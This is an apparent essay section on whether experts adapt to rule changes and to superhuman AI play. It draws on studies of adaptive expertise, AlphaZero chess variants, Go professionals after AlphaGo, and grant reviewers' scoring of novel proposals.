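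She also found that humility seemed to protect experts from the effects of wanting to look competent. This result needs to be replicated, because she tested 18 versions of her model with 90% confidence intervals, and about two would be expected to look significant by chance. Also, nobody in the survey faced a changed rule.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine expertise from adaptive expertise. Routine and adaptive experts do equally well on familiar problems, but adaptive experts also understand why a procedure works and when it doesn't, so they can change it or devise another when the situation is new.

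Two bridge players might both follow the maxim "third hand high" without a mistake for years. One has learned it only as a rule, while the other knows that a high card stops the opponents from winning the trick with a low one and may also win the lead. Under the lowest-card rule, the second player can see at once that the reason about the lead no longer holds. The two players' results under the normal rules would not have shown this difference in understanding.

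Bohle Carbonell and Dailey-Hebert (2021), in *Routine Expertise, Adaptive Expertise, and Task and Environmental Influences*, list three conditions that Hatano and Inagaki thought would help or hinder adaptive expertise:

- Natural variation: someone who gardens outdoors has to deal with changing sun and rain, and so learns more about what plants need than someone in a greenhouse with controlled light and heat.
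- Low stakes: people experiment less when a failed attempt would cost them a lot.
- Time to understand: people who live or work where speed counts most have little reason to ask why a method works.

The need for variation seems to conflict with the conditions under which people become experts. People need a predictable task with clear feedback to form reliable schemas, but if the task is entirely predictable, they never learn which parts of their method depend on circumstances. The gardener benefits because the weather varies while the biology of the plants stays the same. If the plants' needs also changed at random every week, she could not learn how to care for them.

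Routines can help people adapt. Bohle Carbonell and Dailey-Hebert point out that most complex work mixes standard steps with unfamiliar ones. A programmer sets up folders in much the same way for every project. Because this takes little thought, she has more attention left for noticing what is different about the new project. A beginner who still has to think about the folders may miss the difference.

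If researchers call people adaptive experts because they coped with a change, they can't then use adaptive expertise to explain why those people coped. Ward, Schraagen and colleagues (2019) come close to this circularity in *Reflections on the Study of Expertise and Its Implications for Tomorrow's World* when they call adaptive skill the essential ingredient of success in complex work and want it at the centre of any future definition of expertise. By such a definition, an experienced professional who can't adapt isn't an expert, so no experiment could show that experts adapt badly, which is the new-game objection in reverse. But Ward and colleagues also treat it as an empirical question whether experts adapt better than others within their own domain. Researchers can answer that question only if they choose the experts on other grounds, such as results under the old rules.

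Some studies measure knowledge separately from adaptation. In three simulation studies that Bohle Carbonell and colleagues reviewed, participants trained on a task and then faced a harder version. Their knowledge correlated with their performance on the harder version at .38 to .50, so it accounted for 14% to 25% of the variation in performance. That is several times the share for experience of change, though the simulations tested knowledge and performance on a single task, while the surveys relied on supervisors' general impressions. Entrenchment should matter when old knowledge becomes wrong, but the harder versions only made the task more difficult.

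However, one classroom study they reviewed found that students with more prior knowledge improved less when learning to look at unfamiliar engineering problems from several angles. It compared four groups, from high school to the third year of university. The study's explanation is that years of drill had taught the more knowledgeable students to match each type of problem with one method. They may also have had less room to improve, but if drill was the cause, the problem was how they had practised rather than how much they knew.

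### Consultants and restaurant managers

In *Adaptive expertise* (2002), the psychologists Susan Barnett and Barbara Koslowski asked business consultants, restaurant managers and undergraduates who weren't studying business to solve unfamiliar problems about running a restaurant. The consultants did better than both other groups, even though they had no restaurant experience.

*Deep Processing and Expertise*, an earlier conference report (Barnett and Koslowski, 1997), describes the method. The researchers interviewed people one at a time, asking open "what if" questions about a series of challenges to a hypothetical restaurant, and scored the answers for good solutions and for signs of reasoning about causes. If a rival restaurant opened next door, for example, a manager might say that he would cut his prices because that worked the last time. Someone who reasons about causes might first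 ask whether the two places would attract the same customers, and how a price cut would affect the profit on each meal.

According to Bohle Carbonell and colleagues, experience in business consulting predicted performance in the 2002 study, but neither general education nor business education did. The statistics in their review imply that consulting experience accounted for about 13% of the variation in scores that nothing else in the analysis explained, and reasoning from theory for about 32%. These are rough estimates, because the analysis covered only about 30 people. The consultants seemed to do better because of how they reasoned, which Barnett and Koslowski think they learned by working on many different businesses.

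Barnett and Koslowski argue that experience deepens understanding only if it varies in theoretically meaningful ways. A restaurant manager sees new customers, staff and menus every month, but the way the business works stays the same. Similarly, Beth, the tax adviser, deals with changes to reliefs every spring. If only the rates and limits change, she gets practice at looking up new numbers, which may not help her much when the government abolishes a relief altogether.

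The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers judged answers against those of two professors who specialised in restaurant management and also had broader business experience. These professors may reason more like consultants than like managers. The format may also have suited the consultants, since their work involves talking through hypothetical problems, whereas managers might handle a real crisis better than they can describe it. Consultancies also select people who reason well about unfamiliar cases, so their staff could have had this ability before becoming consultants.

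Barnett and Koslowski reply that if the consultants were simply more intelligent, they should also have reasoned well about rare situations, such as the outbreak of war. Instead, the consultants did worse on those questions, and their use of causal reasoning fell by more than the other groups' did. This isn't decisive, because the consultants started higher and so had more to lose, and in Lang and Bliese's experiment people with higher general ability also lost more when a task changed. A better control would be to test new hires at consultancies before they had worked with any clients.

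The 1997 report also includes professors of philosophy and social science. They had no business experience, but they used more causal reasoning than the undergraduates and gave better answers. Experience outside a field can apparently help with problems inside it, as Dane's advice about outside tasks roughly assumes. However, the professors also differed from the undergraduates in age and schooling, not only in the problems they worked on. And because the principles of business hadn't changed, the study shows who copes with an unfamiliar problem but doesn't test who gives up a rule that has stopped being true.

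### Changes that affect the strategy in use

The psychologist José Cañas and his colleagues asked why people who have become good at a task cope with some changes to it and not others. They published a first study in 2003 and a follow-up, *Cognitive inflexibility and the development and use of strategies*, in 2005. According to the follow-up, inflexibility harms performance only when the change is relevant to the strategy the person is using.

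Researchers can study this with a computer game called FireChief. As De Obeso Orendain describes it, players have 260 seconds to fight fires that spread across a landscape of forest, clearings and property, using trucks and helicopters. The experimenter can set the wind, the positions of the first fires and the starting positions of the vehicles.

Suppose half the players have learned to rely on helicopters and the other half on trucks, and both strategies score 80. The experimenter then makes the helicopters much slower. If nobody changes strategy, the helicopter players lose 20 points and the truck players lose none, so the average drop is 10. If three-quarters of the players had relied on helicopters, the average drop would have been 15, even though the players were no more or less flexible. Two studies of the same change could therefore disagree about how badly skilled people adapt because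 their participants preferred different strategies.

A beginner with no settled strategy isn't especially vulnerable to any one change. An expert with a single strategy is badly affected by some changes and hardly affected by others, while an expert with two good strategies can switch when one stops working. So it would help to know how many workable methods an expert has, as well as how long she has practised.

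Training seems to influence how well people adapt. De Obeso and Wood (2012) built a computer model of FireChief players whose earlier training had made them more or less flexible. The model, based on a later version of Anderson's theory of skill, also became more or less rigid in its choice of strategy depending on its training. So a difference in practice is enough to produce a difference in flexibility, at least in a simulated player with no personality or motives.

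The chess experiments by Bilalić and colleagues also suggest that knowing more solutions protects experts. The grandmasters resisted the familiar checkmate that misled most of the masters. Everyone noticed that mate first and then looked for a better one. The grandmasters didn't succeed by searching longer, since they found the better mate after a median of 7 seconds, while the players who missed it gave up after 8 or 9. Bilalić and colleagues think the strongest players remembered the less familiar pattern better, so it came to mind in time. A second experiment used more ordinary positions and asked for the best move. Every expert who missed it found it once the familiar alternative was removed, and a drop of 100 rating points cut the odds of finding it in the original position by almost half. These results don't show that grandmasters would cope well with a rule change.

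Trinh describes a related argument by the psychologist Anders Ericsson, that people become inflexible when they stop practising deliberately once they are good enough. As a skill becomes automatic, they lose some control over it, and their performance levels off. The best performers avoid this by constantly looking for things to improve. If Ericsson is right, two people with the same years of experience could differ greatly in how well they adapt. But Trinh notes that the evidence comes mostly from competitive fields such as sport and music, and that little of it shows how much experts change after feedback.

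### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Outside the laboratory, big changes in a field are rare, and researchers can't choose who experiences them. One such change came with the collapse of the Soviet Union. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from their Western colleagues and were ahead of them in some areas. After the collapse, their results became much easier to get, so some areas of mathematics suddenly moved faster than others.

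In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Florenta Teodoridis, Michaël Bikard and Keyvan Vakili (2019) compared specialists, who had concentrated on a narrow area, with generalists, who had worked across several. Specialists gained an advantage where the pace of change increased, while generalists did best where it was slower. This is the opposite of what we would expect if deep knowledge made people rigid. Teodoridis and colleagues argue that people need deep knowledge to understand and use new results at the frontier.

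This is a serious problem for the view that specialists always suffer from change, but it is less informative about changes in deep rules. The specialists had to learn new results, and perhaps abandon a project that someone had already finished, but they didn't have to unlearn the mathematics. A proved theorem stays true when a colleague from Moscow publishes a stronger one. The study compares two groups of working mathematicians, so it provides no direct evidence about novices.

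Some of the specialists' advantage may have come from their collaborators. Teodoridis and colleagues found that specialists became more attractive as collaborators where the field sped up, and generalists where it slowed down. A specialist could therefore have published better work because good colleagues wanted to work with her, even if she absorbed the new ideas no faster than anyone else. That would be a benefit of expertise, but not evidence that she thought more flexibly. Specialists may also have had a stronger incentive to master the Soviet results, because their careers depended on that one area, whereas generalists could turn to something else.

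Comparisons of experts and novices often confound experience with age. Bilalić and colleagues quote Thomas Kuhn's claim that the people who make fundamental inventions have almost always been "very young or very new to the field". Writers use it as evidence that experience makes scientists rigid, but youth could be the explanation instead. Someone who moves into physics at fifty is new to the field, and someone who has done little else since the age of twelve may be an entrenched expert at twenty-five. Only people like these can show whether being new matters apart from age, and they are less common than young novices and older experts.

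### What a change in sporting rules could show

When a sport changes its rules, experts' results can fall for reasons unrelated to entrenchment. Sport otherwise seems a good place to study experts after a rule change, because the change has a known date and everyone's results are public.

In 2001, international table tennis shortened its games from 21 points to 11. Suppose a strong player wins 55% of points against a weaker one, both before and after the change. She wins about 75% of games to 21 but only about 69% of games to 11, because luck matters more in a shorter game. A researcher who compared games won would see her lose some of her advantage, even though neither player's skill had changed. Comparing the percentage of points won would avoid this error.

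Selection can hide a real drop in experts' performance. Suppose 100 veterans score 80 on average before a rule change. Afterwards, 70 of them average 76, and the other 30 average 52 and soon retire. The full group's average has fallen by about 11 points, to 69, but a researcher who looks only at players still competing a year later sees a drop of 4. Beginners who do badly may also give up, so the comparison between veterans and beginners could be wrong in either direction.

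Veterans may also have less reason to adapt. A player who plans to retire next season gains little from rebuilding her serve, while a teenager can expect to use a new one for fifteen years. Older players may also recover more slowly from the extra training. Researchers could separate these effects from entrenchment by comparing veterans with players of the same age who took up the sport late, and by following a league that kept the old rules. They would also need to include everyone who competed before the change, even those who then quit.

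### Who has the advantage?

Experts have the advantage when most of what they know is still true, which is probably why Frensch and Sternberg's bridge experts stayed ahead. They also have it when new knowledge builds on what they already know, as it did for the specialist mathematicians. Understanding why a method works helps them too, although the evidence for this is weaker because it comes mainly from consultants who faced problems that were new but followed the same principles.

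Novices are most likely to outperform experts when the familiar response is now wrong and people have to answer quickly, as in Shiffrin and Schneider's letter task. More practised participants also made more errors on Woltz and Gardner's number puzzles. Both tasks were narrow, and a beginner could learn them in minutes. In most professions, a novice lacks so much useful knowledge that an old habit would have to impair the expert's performance severely before the novice did better.

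The tax study suggests that this can happen in professional work too, since a familiar rule apparently misled the most senior practitioners. But a single problem is a hard test for an expert, because she can't use the rest of what she knows about tax. Over a year's work, she would also meet hundreds of questions that the decision didn't affect, and she should still do better than a student on those.

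Some of these conditions can help an expert adapt while others hinder her. An adviser who hears about a new tax law has time to think and probably understands the reasons for it, so she should adapt well. But if the tax agency takes three years to correct her mistakes, she may never discover which of her old habits still work. A less experienced colleague who looks up every answer could be more reliable on the few questions whose answers have changed, while the expert remains better at nearly everything else.

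## Is a superhuman AI solution like a change in the rules?

When a government rewrites a tax relief, the right answer to a client's question changes, and an expert may have to give up a belief that used to be true. An expert may also have to give up a belief when a computer program finds a better move in chess or Go, but that belief was never true, because the rules haven't changed and the move was just as good before the program found it.

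### Three reasons an expert's knowledge can fail

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two ways a task can change after someone has learned it. In a concept shift, the correct answer to the same case changes. The lowest-card rule in bridge is an example, because it can change which card is best to play from the same hand. In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but the correct answer to each case stays the same. A doctor who moves from a children's ward to a care home sees different patients, but the right treatment for any given patient hasn't changed.

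A concept shift changes P(*y* | *x*), the probability that *y* is the correct answer to a given case *x*. A covariate shift changes only P(*x*), how often each case comes up.

A superhuman program doesn't change a game's rules, so it can't cause a concept shift in the game itself. It can cause a covariate shift by leading play into positions that people never produced. It can also show that experts had misjudged a familiar option all along, which changes people's beliefs but not the cases or the correct answers.

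These changes affect two of an expert's abilities differently. One is pattern knowledge, which lets her recognise a kind of position and immediately think of a suitable move. The other is calculation, which means working out, move by move, what would follow.

- Changed rule: her patterns now suggest bad moves. She can still calculate with the new rule, but she has to stop somewhere and judge the position she has reached, and that judgement rests on the old patterns.
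- Unfamiliar positions: her patterns are still right where they apply, but fewer of them apply. Calculation works as before, though it takes longer because recognition no longer narrows down the moves to consider.
- Misjudged option: most of her patterns are sound, but one carries the wrong verdict. Calculation might have exposed the error, except that she dismissed the move before she began to calculate.

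The last two cases can combine, as they do for Kilov's chess player. The rules stay the same, but she stops being an expert once a good reply to her favourite opening becomes widely known. Suppose she scores 60% in games that reach the opening and 45% in all others. If 80% of her games reach it, she scores 57% overall. Once opponents learn to avoid it and only 20% of her games reach it, she scores 48%, though she plays every position as well as before.

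That would be a pure covariate shift. But a good reply also lowers her 60%, because the opening was never as good as everyone thought.

### Chess under other rules

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learns a game by playing against itself, without human examples, so it can show what good play looks like under rules that people have hardly tried. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained it separately on ordinary chess and on nine variants. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a member of the team, studied the resulting games.

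Chess beginners learn that a knight or a bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Tomašev and colleagues estimated these values for each set of rules from 10,000 fast games that AlphaZero played against itself. They fitted a simple formula:

predicted result = tanh(*w* · *d*)

Here *d* lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side has than the other, and *w* gives the weight of each piece. The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Dividing every weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns.

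| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawns move only one square at a time | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
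| Pawns may step back one square | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns may also move two squares from the third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.3 |
| Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may step sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

In ordinary chess, giving up a knight for two pawns loses about one pawn's worth of material. If pawns can step sideways, the same trade gains a little. An expert who rejects it at a glance would be wrong because of something she correctly learned about ordinary chess. A concept shift makes pattern knowledge misleading in this way.

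Much of what she knows about the other pieces still holds, however. A queen is worth about 3.1 knights under the ordinary rules and 3.3 when pawns can step sideways. All four values in the bottom row are lower, mainly because they are measured in pawns and the pawn has become stronger. A player who understands this can correct most of her material judgements by revising only the pawn's value.

A rule change can also make other knowledge obsolete while barely changing piece values. Castling lets a player move the king towards the safety of a corner and bring out a rook in a single turn. Banning it hardly affects what the pieces are worth, but Kramnik writes that most of the opening lines players have memorised no longer apply. He expects the patterns of the late middlegame and endgame to stay the same.

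Tomašev and colleagues measured this loss of opening knowledge. For each sequence of opening moves *s*, they compared *p*(*s*), its probability under the altered rules according to AlphaZero's network, with *q*(*s*), its probability in ordinary chess. The relative entropy is the average of ln(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)) over the openings that arise in the variant. If stalemate counts as a win, it is 2.50, which means that a typical opening in the variant is about 12 times as likely there as in ordinary chess. Without castling, the relative entropy is 13.19 and the ratio is over 500,000. If pawns move only one square at a time, they are 20.28 and over 600 million. The ratios grow so large because small differences multiply with every move. No such measure exists for the altered rules in the bridge study, so it is hard to say how deep those changes were.

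Kramnik finds some of the patterns "alien" in the chess variant where pawns can step sideways. In ordinary chess, strong players often plan a whole game around a pawn that the opponent can't easily defend, but in this variant no such weakness is permanent. He thinks players would have to rethink each position and rely on deep calculation. They would probably calculate less well at first, since they couldn't trust their judgement of the positions at the end of each line.

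AlphaZero started from scratch each time, so these results show how much a human player would have to relearn, but not how long it would take or whether old habits would get in the way. The piece values are rough estimates, though those for ordinary chess are close to the textbook values. When grandmasters played without castling at a tournament in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of the games had a winner, far more than is usual at that level. The players may have made more mistakes because the game was unfamiliar, or the game itself may be sharper. Without novices to compare them with, the tournament provides little evidence about entrenchment.

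### Move 37 and the corner invasion

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Lee and other experts expected him to win them all, but he lost four.

The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Professionals knew this kind of move but normally played it closer to the edge, because playing it on the fifth line lets the opponent take a lot of territory between it and the edge. One commentator said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, found it strange and then beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to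 reply. DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, treat move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge found only in a machine. The move produced a position that professionals would almost never have reached on their own, so it looks like a covariate shift. It may also have corrected a general belief that such moves concede too much.

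AlphaGo's win doesn't show how good move 37 was, because a program that strong would probably have won with a more ordinary move too. A proper check would be to play the game out many times from the same position, with and without move 37, and compare the results.

The early corner invasion is a clearer case of an option that experts had misjudged. Players often begin by placing a stone in a corner, on the fourth line from each edge. The opponent can then invade the corner by playing on the third line from each edge. The invader usually gets a small, safe territory, while the other player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Teachers used to warn against invading early, when a wall has the most empty space to influence.

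From 2017, professionals saw the strongest programs repeatedly invade the corner early, and many adopted the move. The rules and the shape of the stones were already familiar, but the programs often left out a pair of moves that traditionally ended the sequence. Those moves secured the corner but strengthened the wall. Professionals had rejected the invasion partly because they assumed that the invader would play them.

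The best players in the world got this wrong even though they knew the result of every game, because a game's result is poor feedback on a single move. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used a superhuman program to assess the opening moves of professionals. Before professionals had access to such programs, each of their moves lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the best move.

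A player would need about 6,400 games with each of the two moves to notice a difference of that size from results alone. (This assumes she wins about half her games and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.) At 100 games a year, that would take 128 years. If everyone avoids a move because of its bad reputation, nobody plays the games needed to test it.

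### How Go professionals changed their play

Choi and colleagues examined the first 30 moves of 24,973 major Go games that 1,241 professionals played between 2015 and 2019. In February 2017, a new version of Leela, the first publicly available program to surpass the best human players, gave everyone access to superhuman analysis. The researchers compared each move with the best one according to Leela's successor, Leela Zero. Players can't use programs during a professional game, so any improvement had to come from what they had learned beforehand.

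After the release, the average loss per move fell by about 0.76 percentage points, or 30%. Players chose the program's top-rated move more often. They also made a third fewer moves that lost ten points or more, and the worst mistake in each game shrank by about a fifth.

These figures are somewhat circular because the researchers graded the moves with the same sort of program that players had studied, so a player who copied the program's errors would also seem to improve. But players under 27, whose moves improved more, also began to win more often against older players. They won 53.1% of those games in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After statistical adjustments the increase was only 2.4 percentage points, but it doesn't depend on a program's evaluation of the moves.

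In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues studied a much longer period, using more than 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, players made better moves and more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged people to break with traditional strategies and explore. Their paper opens with Lee Sedol's remark that AlphaGo made him wonder whether the moves he had known were right.

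Players could also have improved by memorising the program's openings. Choi and colleagues found that the younger players' extra gain was 0.20 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.05 over the first 180. They attribute this to greater uncertainty early in a game, when there are more possible moves and players rely more on convention. Memorisation would produce the same difference, since opening positions recur from game to game and later ones rarely do. But it would replace one set of patterns with another without making a player more flexible.

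*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, a 2020 paper on changes in Go after AlphaGo, concludes that observing an AI's reasoning seems to improve people's decisions. Modern Go programs show several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each and the likely replies. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said that professionals used to replay their games with colleagues and debate which moves had been mistakes. Once a program could give the winning chances for every move, he found those discussions almost meaningless.

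Choi and colleagues found no such improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program that was much weaker than the professionals. In *Training with AI Competing Against Humans*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) report that chess computers in the twentieth century did help some players, by serving as practice partners for people who had too few human ones. The benefit went mainly to players who were weaker than the machines. But the computers didn't make typically human mistakes, so people who trained with them didn't learn to exploit those mistakes.

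The games date from a period when players who had learned Go from other people first encountered superhuman programs. Someone who turns professional in 2026 may have studied with such programs since primary school, and so may have fewer human conventions to give up.

### Did younger or stronger players gain more?

Players under 27 improved more than older players, by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points per move depending on the statistical model. We would expect this if long experience made people rigid, since a 45-year-old professional has spent more years avoiding the early corner invasion than a 20-year-old.

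Choi and colleagues offer a different explanation, that younger people distrust algorithms less and find new technology easier to use. They had no record of how much each player studied with a program, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted much less interest. Japanese professionals aren't obviously more entrenched than Chinese ones, so exposure may explain that difference, and a similar difference in exposure could explain the gap between the age groups.

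Younger professionals aren't novices, since most started as small children and a 25-year-old may already have practised for almost twenty years. The study shows that very experienced players improved less than slightly less experienced ones, but it can't show how either group compares with novices.

Players at every skill level improved. The average loss per move fell by up to 45% among the top tenth and by up to 49% among the bottom fifth. The weaker players gained more in absolute terms because they had more mistakes to correct, but the percentage improvements were close. If greater skill made it much harder to give up a wrong belief, the best players should have improved by a smaller percentage than they did.

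### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The Go studies can't show exactly what players learned. Schut and colleagues tested this more directly with four leading chess grandmasters. They searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for "concepts", meaning units of knowledge that lead to a plan. They kept those they could teach to a weaker version of the program and that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

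Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of positions that illustrated three or four concepts. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the continuation it predicted. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
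|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They can't have memorised the answers, because the second set of positions was new.

One of the positions shows what the grandmasters had missed. The grandmaster developed White's bishop directly to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moves it two squares further, so that Black pushes a pawn to attack it, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The only difference is that Black's pawn has moved forward, which leaves the king weaker. White can therefore sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. The grandmaster's knowledge of patterns had led to a natural move, and only calculation could show why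 the detour was better. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's idea "clever".

The evidence is thin, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The study had only four players and no control group. Seeing AlphaZero's answers may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general, rather than the concepts themselves. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, it should be at least 0.3 given these results. The gain would still be more than twice that, so it probably isn't just chance.

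In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that in the final test the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. One rejected a pawn advance because Black had a reply that seemed to keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero's analysis continued for two more moves and showed that the reply left Black's rook badly placed. Schut and colleagues suspect that players fell back on strategies they knew better, even when they had learned the new idea. If so, an expert has to learn to see an unconventional move and also trust it enough to play it.

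### A player gets results, but a judge may not

Professionals who faced superhuman play had advantages that someone judging a single piece of AI work may lack. They could ask the program about any move and see the moves it predicted would follow. They had years to learn, and they lost games if they didn't. The grandmasters had less time, but they also saw the correct answers and the analysis behind them. A judge often sees one solution, gives a verdict and never finds out whether the verdict was right.

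A superhuman solution can resemble a rule change more for such a judge than for a player. Suppose that 90% of moves that break a certain convention are mistakes when people play them, but only 10% are when a superhuman program does. A judge who rejects every such move is right 90% of the time about people and 10% of the time about the program. The rules of the game are the same in both cases, but her shortcut depends on whether a move that looks like this is likely to be good, and the correct answer to that question has changed, which is a concept shift.

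If she can calculate all the consequences of a move, she will judge it correctly whoever proposed it. The more she relies on how the move looks, the more the change of author will mislead her. Telling her that a superhuman program proposed the moves would help, though she might then accept the 10 bad ones along with the 90 good ones.

The chess study doesn't show how often experts make this mistake. Before they were taught, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move only a quarter of the time, but failing to think of a move isn't the same as rejecting it when someone else suggests it. Several praised the ideas after seeing the analysis, but they knew the ideas came from AlphaZero. Studies of people who evaluate research and AI output can address more directly whether experts reject correct but unconventional work when they have less information about it.

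A judge's wrong rejections may also be harder to discover than her wrong approvals. If she approves a bad solution, someone will probably use it and discover the problem, but if she rejects a good one, nobody uses it or learns that it would have worked. Go professionals were in much the same position when they rejected the early corner invasion.

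## Do expert judges reject correct but unconventional work?

Experts sometimes rate new ideas in their field lower than other judges do, but it is much harder to show that the low ratings are mistakes. A consumer who dislikes a new product isn't wrong about it, and nobody finds out what a rejected research proposal would have achieved. Mathematics offers a better test because a computer can check some proofs, regardless of what mathematicians think of them.

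### Knowing the old product

*Entrenched Knowledge Structures and Consumer Response to New Products* (Moreau, Lehmann and Markman, 2001) compared how experts and novices in a product category judged new products. When a product improved on a familiar one without changing how it worked, the experts reported understanding it better than the novices did, saw more net benefits in it and liked it more. When a product worked in a fundamentally different way, the novices gave higher ratings on all three.

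For example, someone who knows film cameras well can see at once why a faster shutter is useful. But a digital camera has no film to choose, load or send away for developing, so much of their knowledge doesn't apply, and they may notice mainly what is missing.

Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001) say in *What Is It?* that to understand a really new product, consumers have to build new knowledge structures instead of just changing old ones, and that they can borrow from product categories they already know. If the camera buyer has saved and deleted files on a computer, for example, she can see why a bad digital photo costs nothing. In the study of entrenched knowledge, experts appreciated the fundamentally different products only when they also had relevant knowledge from a second field. This fits Dane's suggestion that paying attention to tasks outside their field keeps experts flexible.

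The experts fell behind the novices only after the deeper change, as the entrenchment hypothesis predicts. Because the two groups' order reversed, the result doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

However, it doesn't show that the experts judged wrongly. Preferences for products aren't right or wrong, and early versions of a new technology are often worse than the mature one they later replace. The experts' lower ratings of their own understanding may even have been more accurate than the novices' ratings. A novice who thinks of a digital camera as an ordinary camera with a screen may feel that she understands it, while an expert realises how much she would have to relearn.

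*Prior Knowledge and Complacency in New Product Learning* (Wood and Lynch, 2002), which includes the allergy-medicine experiment, measured people's learning against right answers. Better-informed people learned less well, which Wood and Lynch traced to inattention rather than later memory errors. In two of the three studies they controlled how much people knew beforehand, so the result can't just reflect the kind of person who becomes knowledgeable. An expert who skims a solution because she thinks she recognises it could similarly miss the unusual step that makes it work.

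### Grant reviewers and novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger experiment in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They worked with an American medical school to change how it ran a real grant competition for research on hormone-related disease. The school received 150 proposals, and 142 of its researchers each scored 15 randomly chosen ones from 1 to 10 for likely impact, giving 2,130 scores. About a third of the reviewers had published on this kind of disease, another third had written a paper with someone who had, and the rest had done neither. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it.

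Boudreau and colleagues measured how far a proposal lay from a reviewer's own field by comparing its keywords with those of the reviewer's papers. They measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life sciences research. The average proposal had about 12 keywords, and 12 keywords form 66 pairs. If six of those pairs had never appeared together, about 9% were new.

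Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. After adjusting for differences between proposals and for each reviewer's general severity, the closest reviewers scored a proposal about 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones, or about half the standard deviation of the adjusted scores (1.7 points). Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so the gap can't be due to specialists receiving worse proposals.

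Very novel proposals also scored lower. A straight-line estimate puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel one, after adjusting for factors such as topic, length and the author's publication record. The line is only a rough guide, because a little novelty raised scores and most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. The estimate also uses only 689 of the scores, and the researchers could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty.

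If experts' schemas made them reject unconventional work, the penalty for novelty should have been larger among reviewers who knew the topic best. Boudreau and colleagues found no significant sign of this. Specialists gave lower scores overall, and reviewers marked down very novel proposals whether or not the topic was their own. The study could have missed a modest difference in the penalty. All the reviewers were accomplished researchers, with 101 publications on average, so the study can't show how students or laypeople would have scored the same proposals.

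Boudreau and colleagues didn't know the correct verdicts, and they designed the study so that they wouldn't need to. They think specialists gave lower scores because specialists noticed more flaws, which would make their verdicts better informed. They think novel proposals scored low because reviewers stretched their existing knowledge too far and so misunderstood the new ideas. But they accept that very novel proposals may be worse on average. Two topics may never have been combined because the combination is a bad idea.

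Self-interest is another possible explanation, since a reviewer might want to hold back a rival. Boudreau and colleagues reasoned that self-interested reviewers would be especially hard on novel proposals close to their own work, but the reviewers weren't. Familiarity can also help an applicant. A study of review committees at the US National Institutes of Health found that proposals were more likely to win funding if they cited a committee member. Those reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together, so this finding may not conflict with that of Boudreau and colleagues.

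### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

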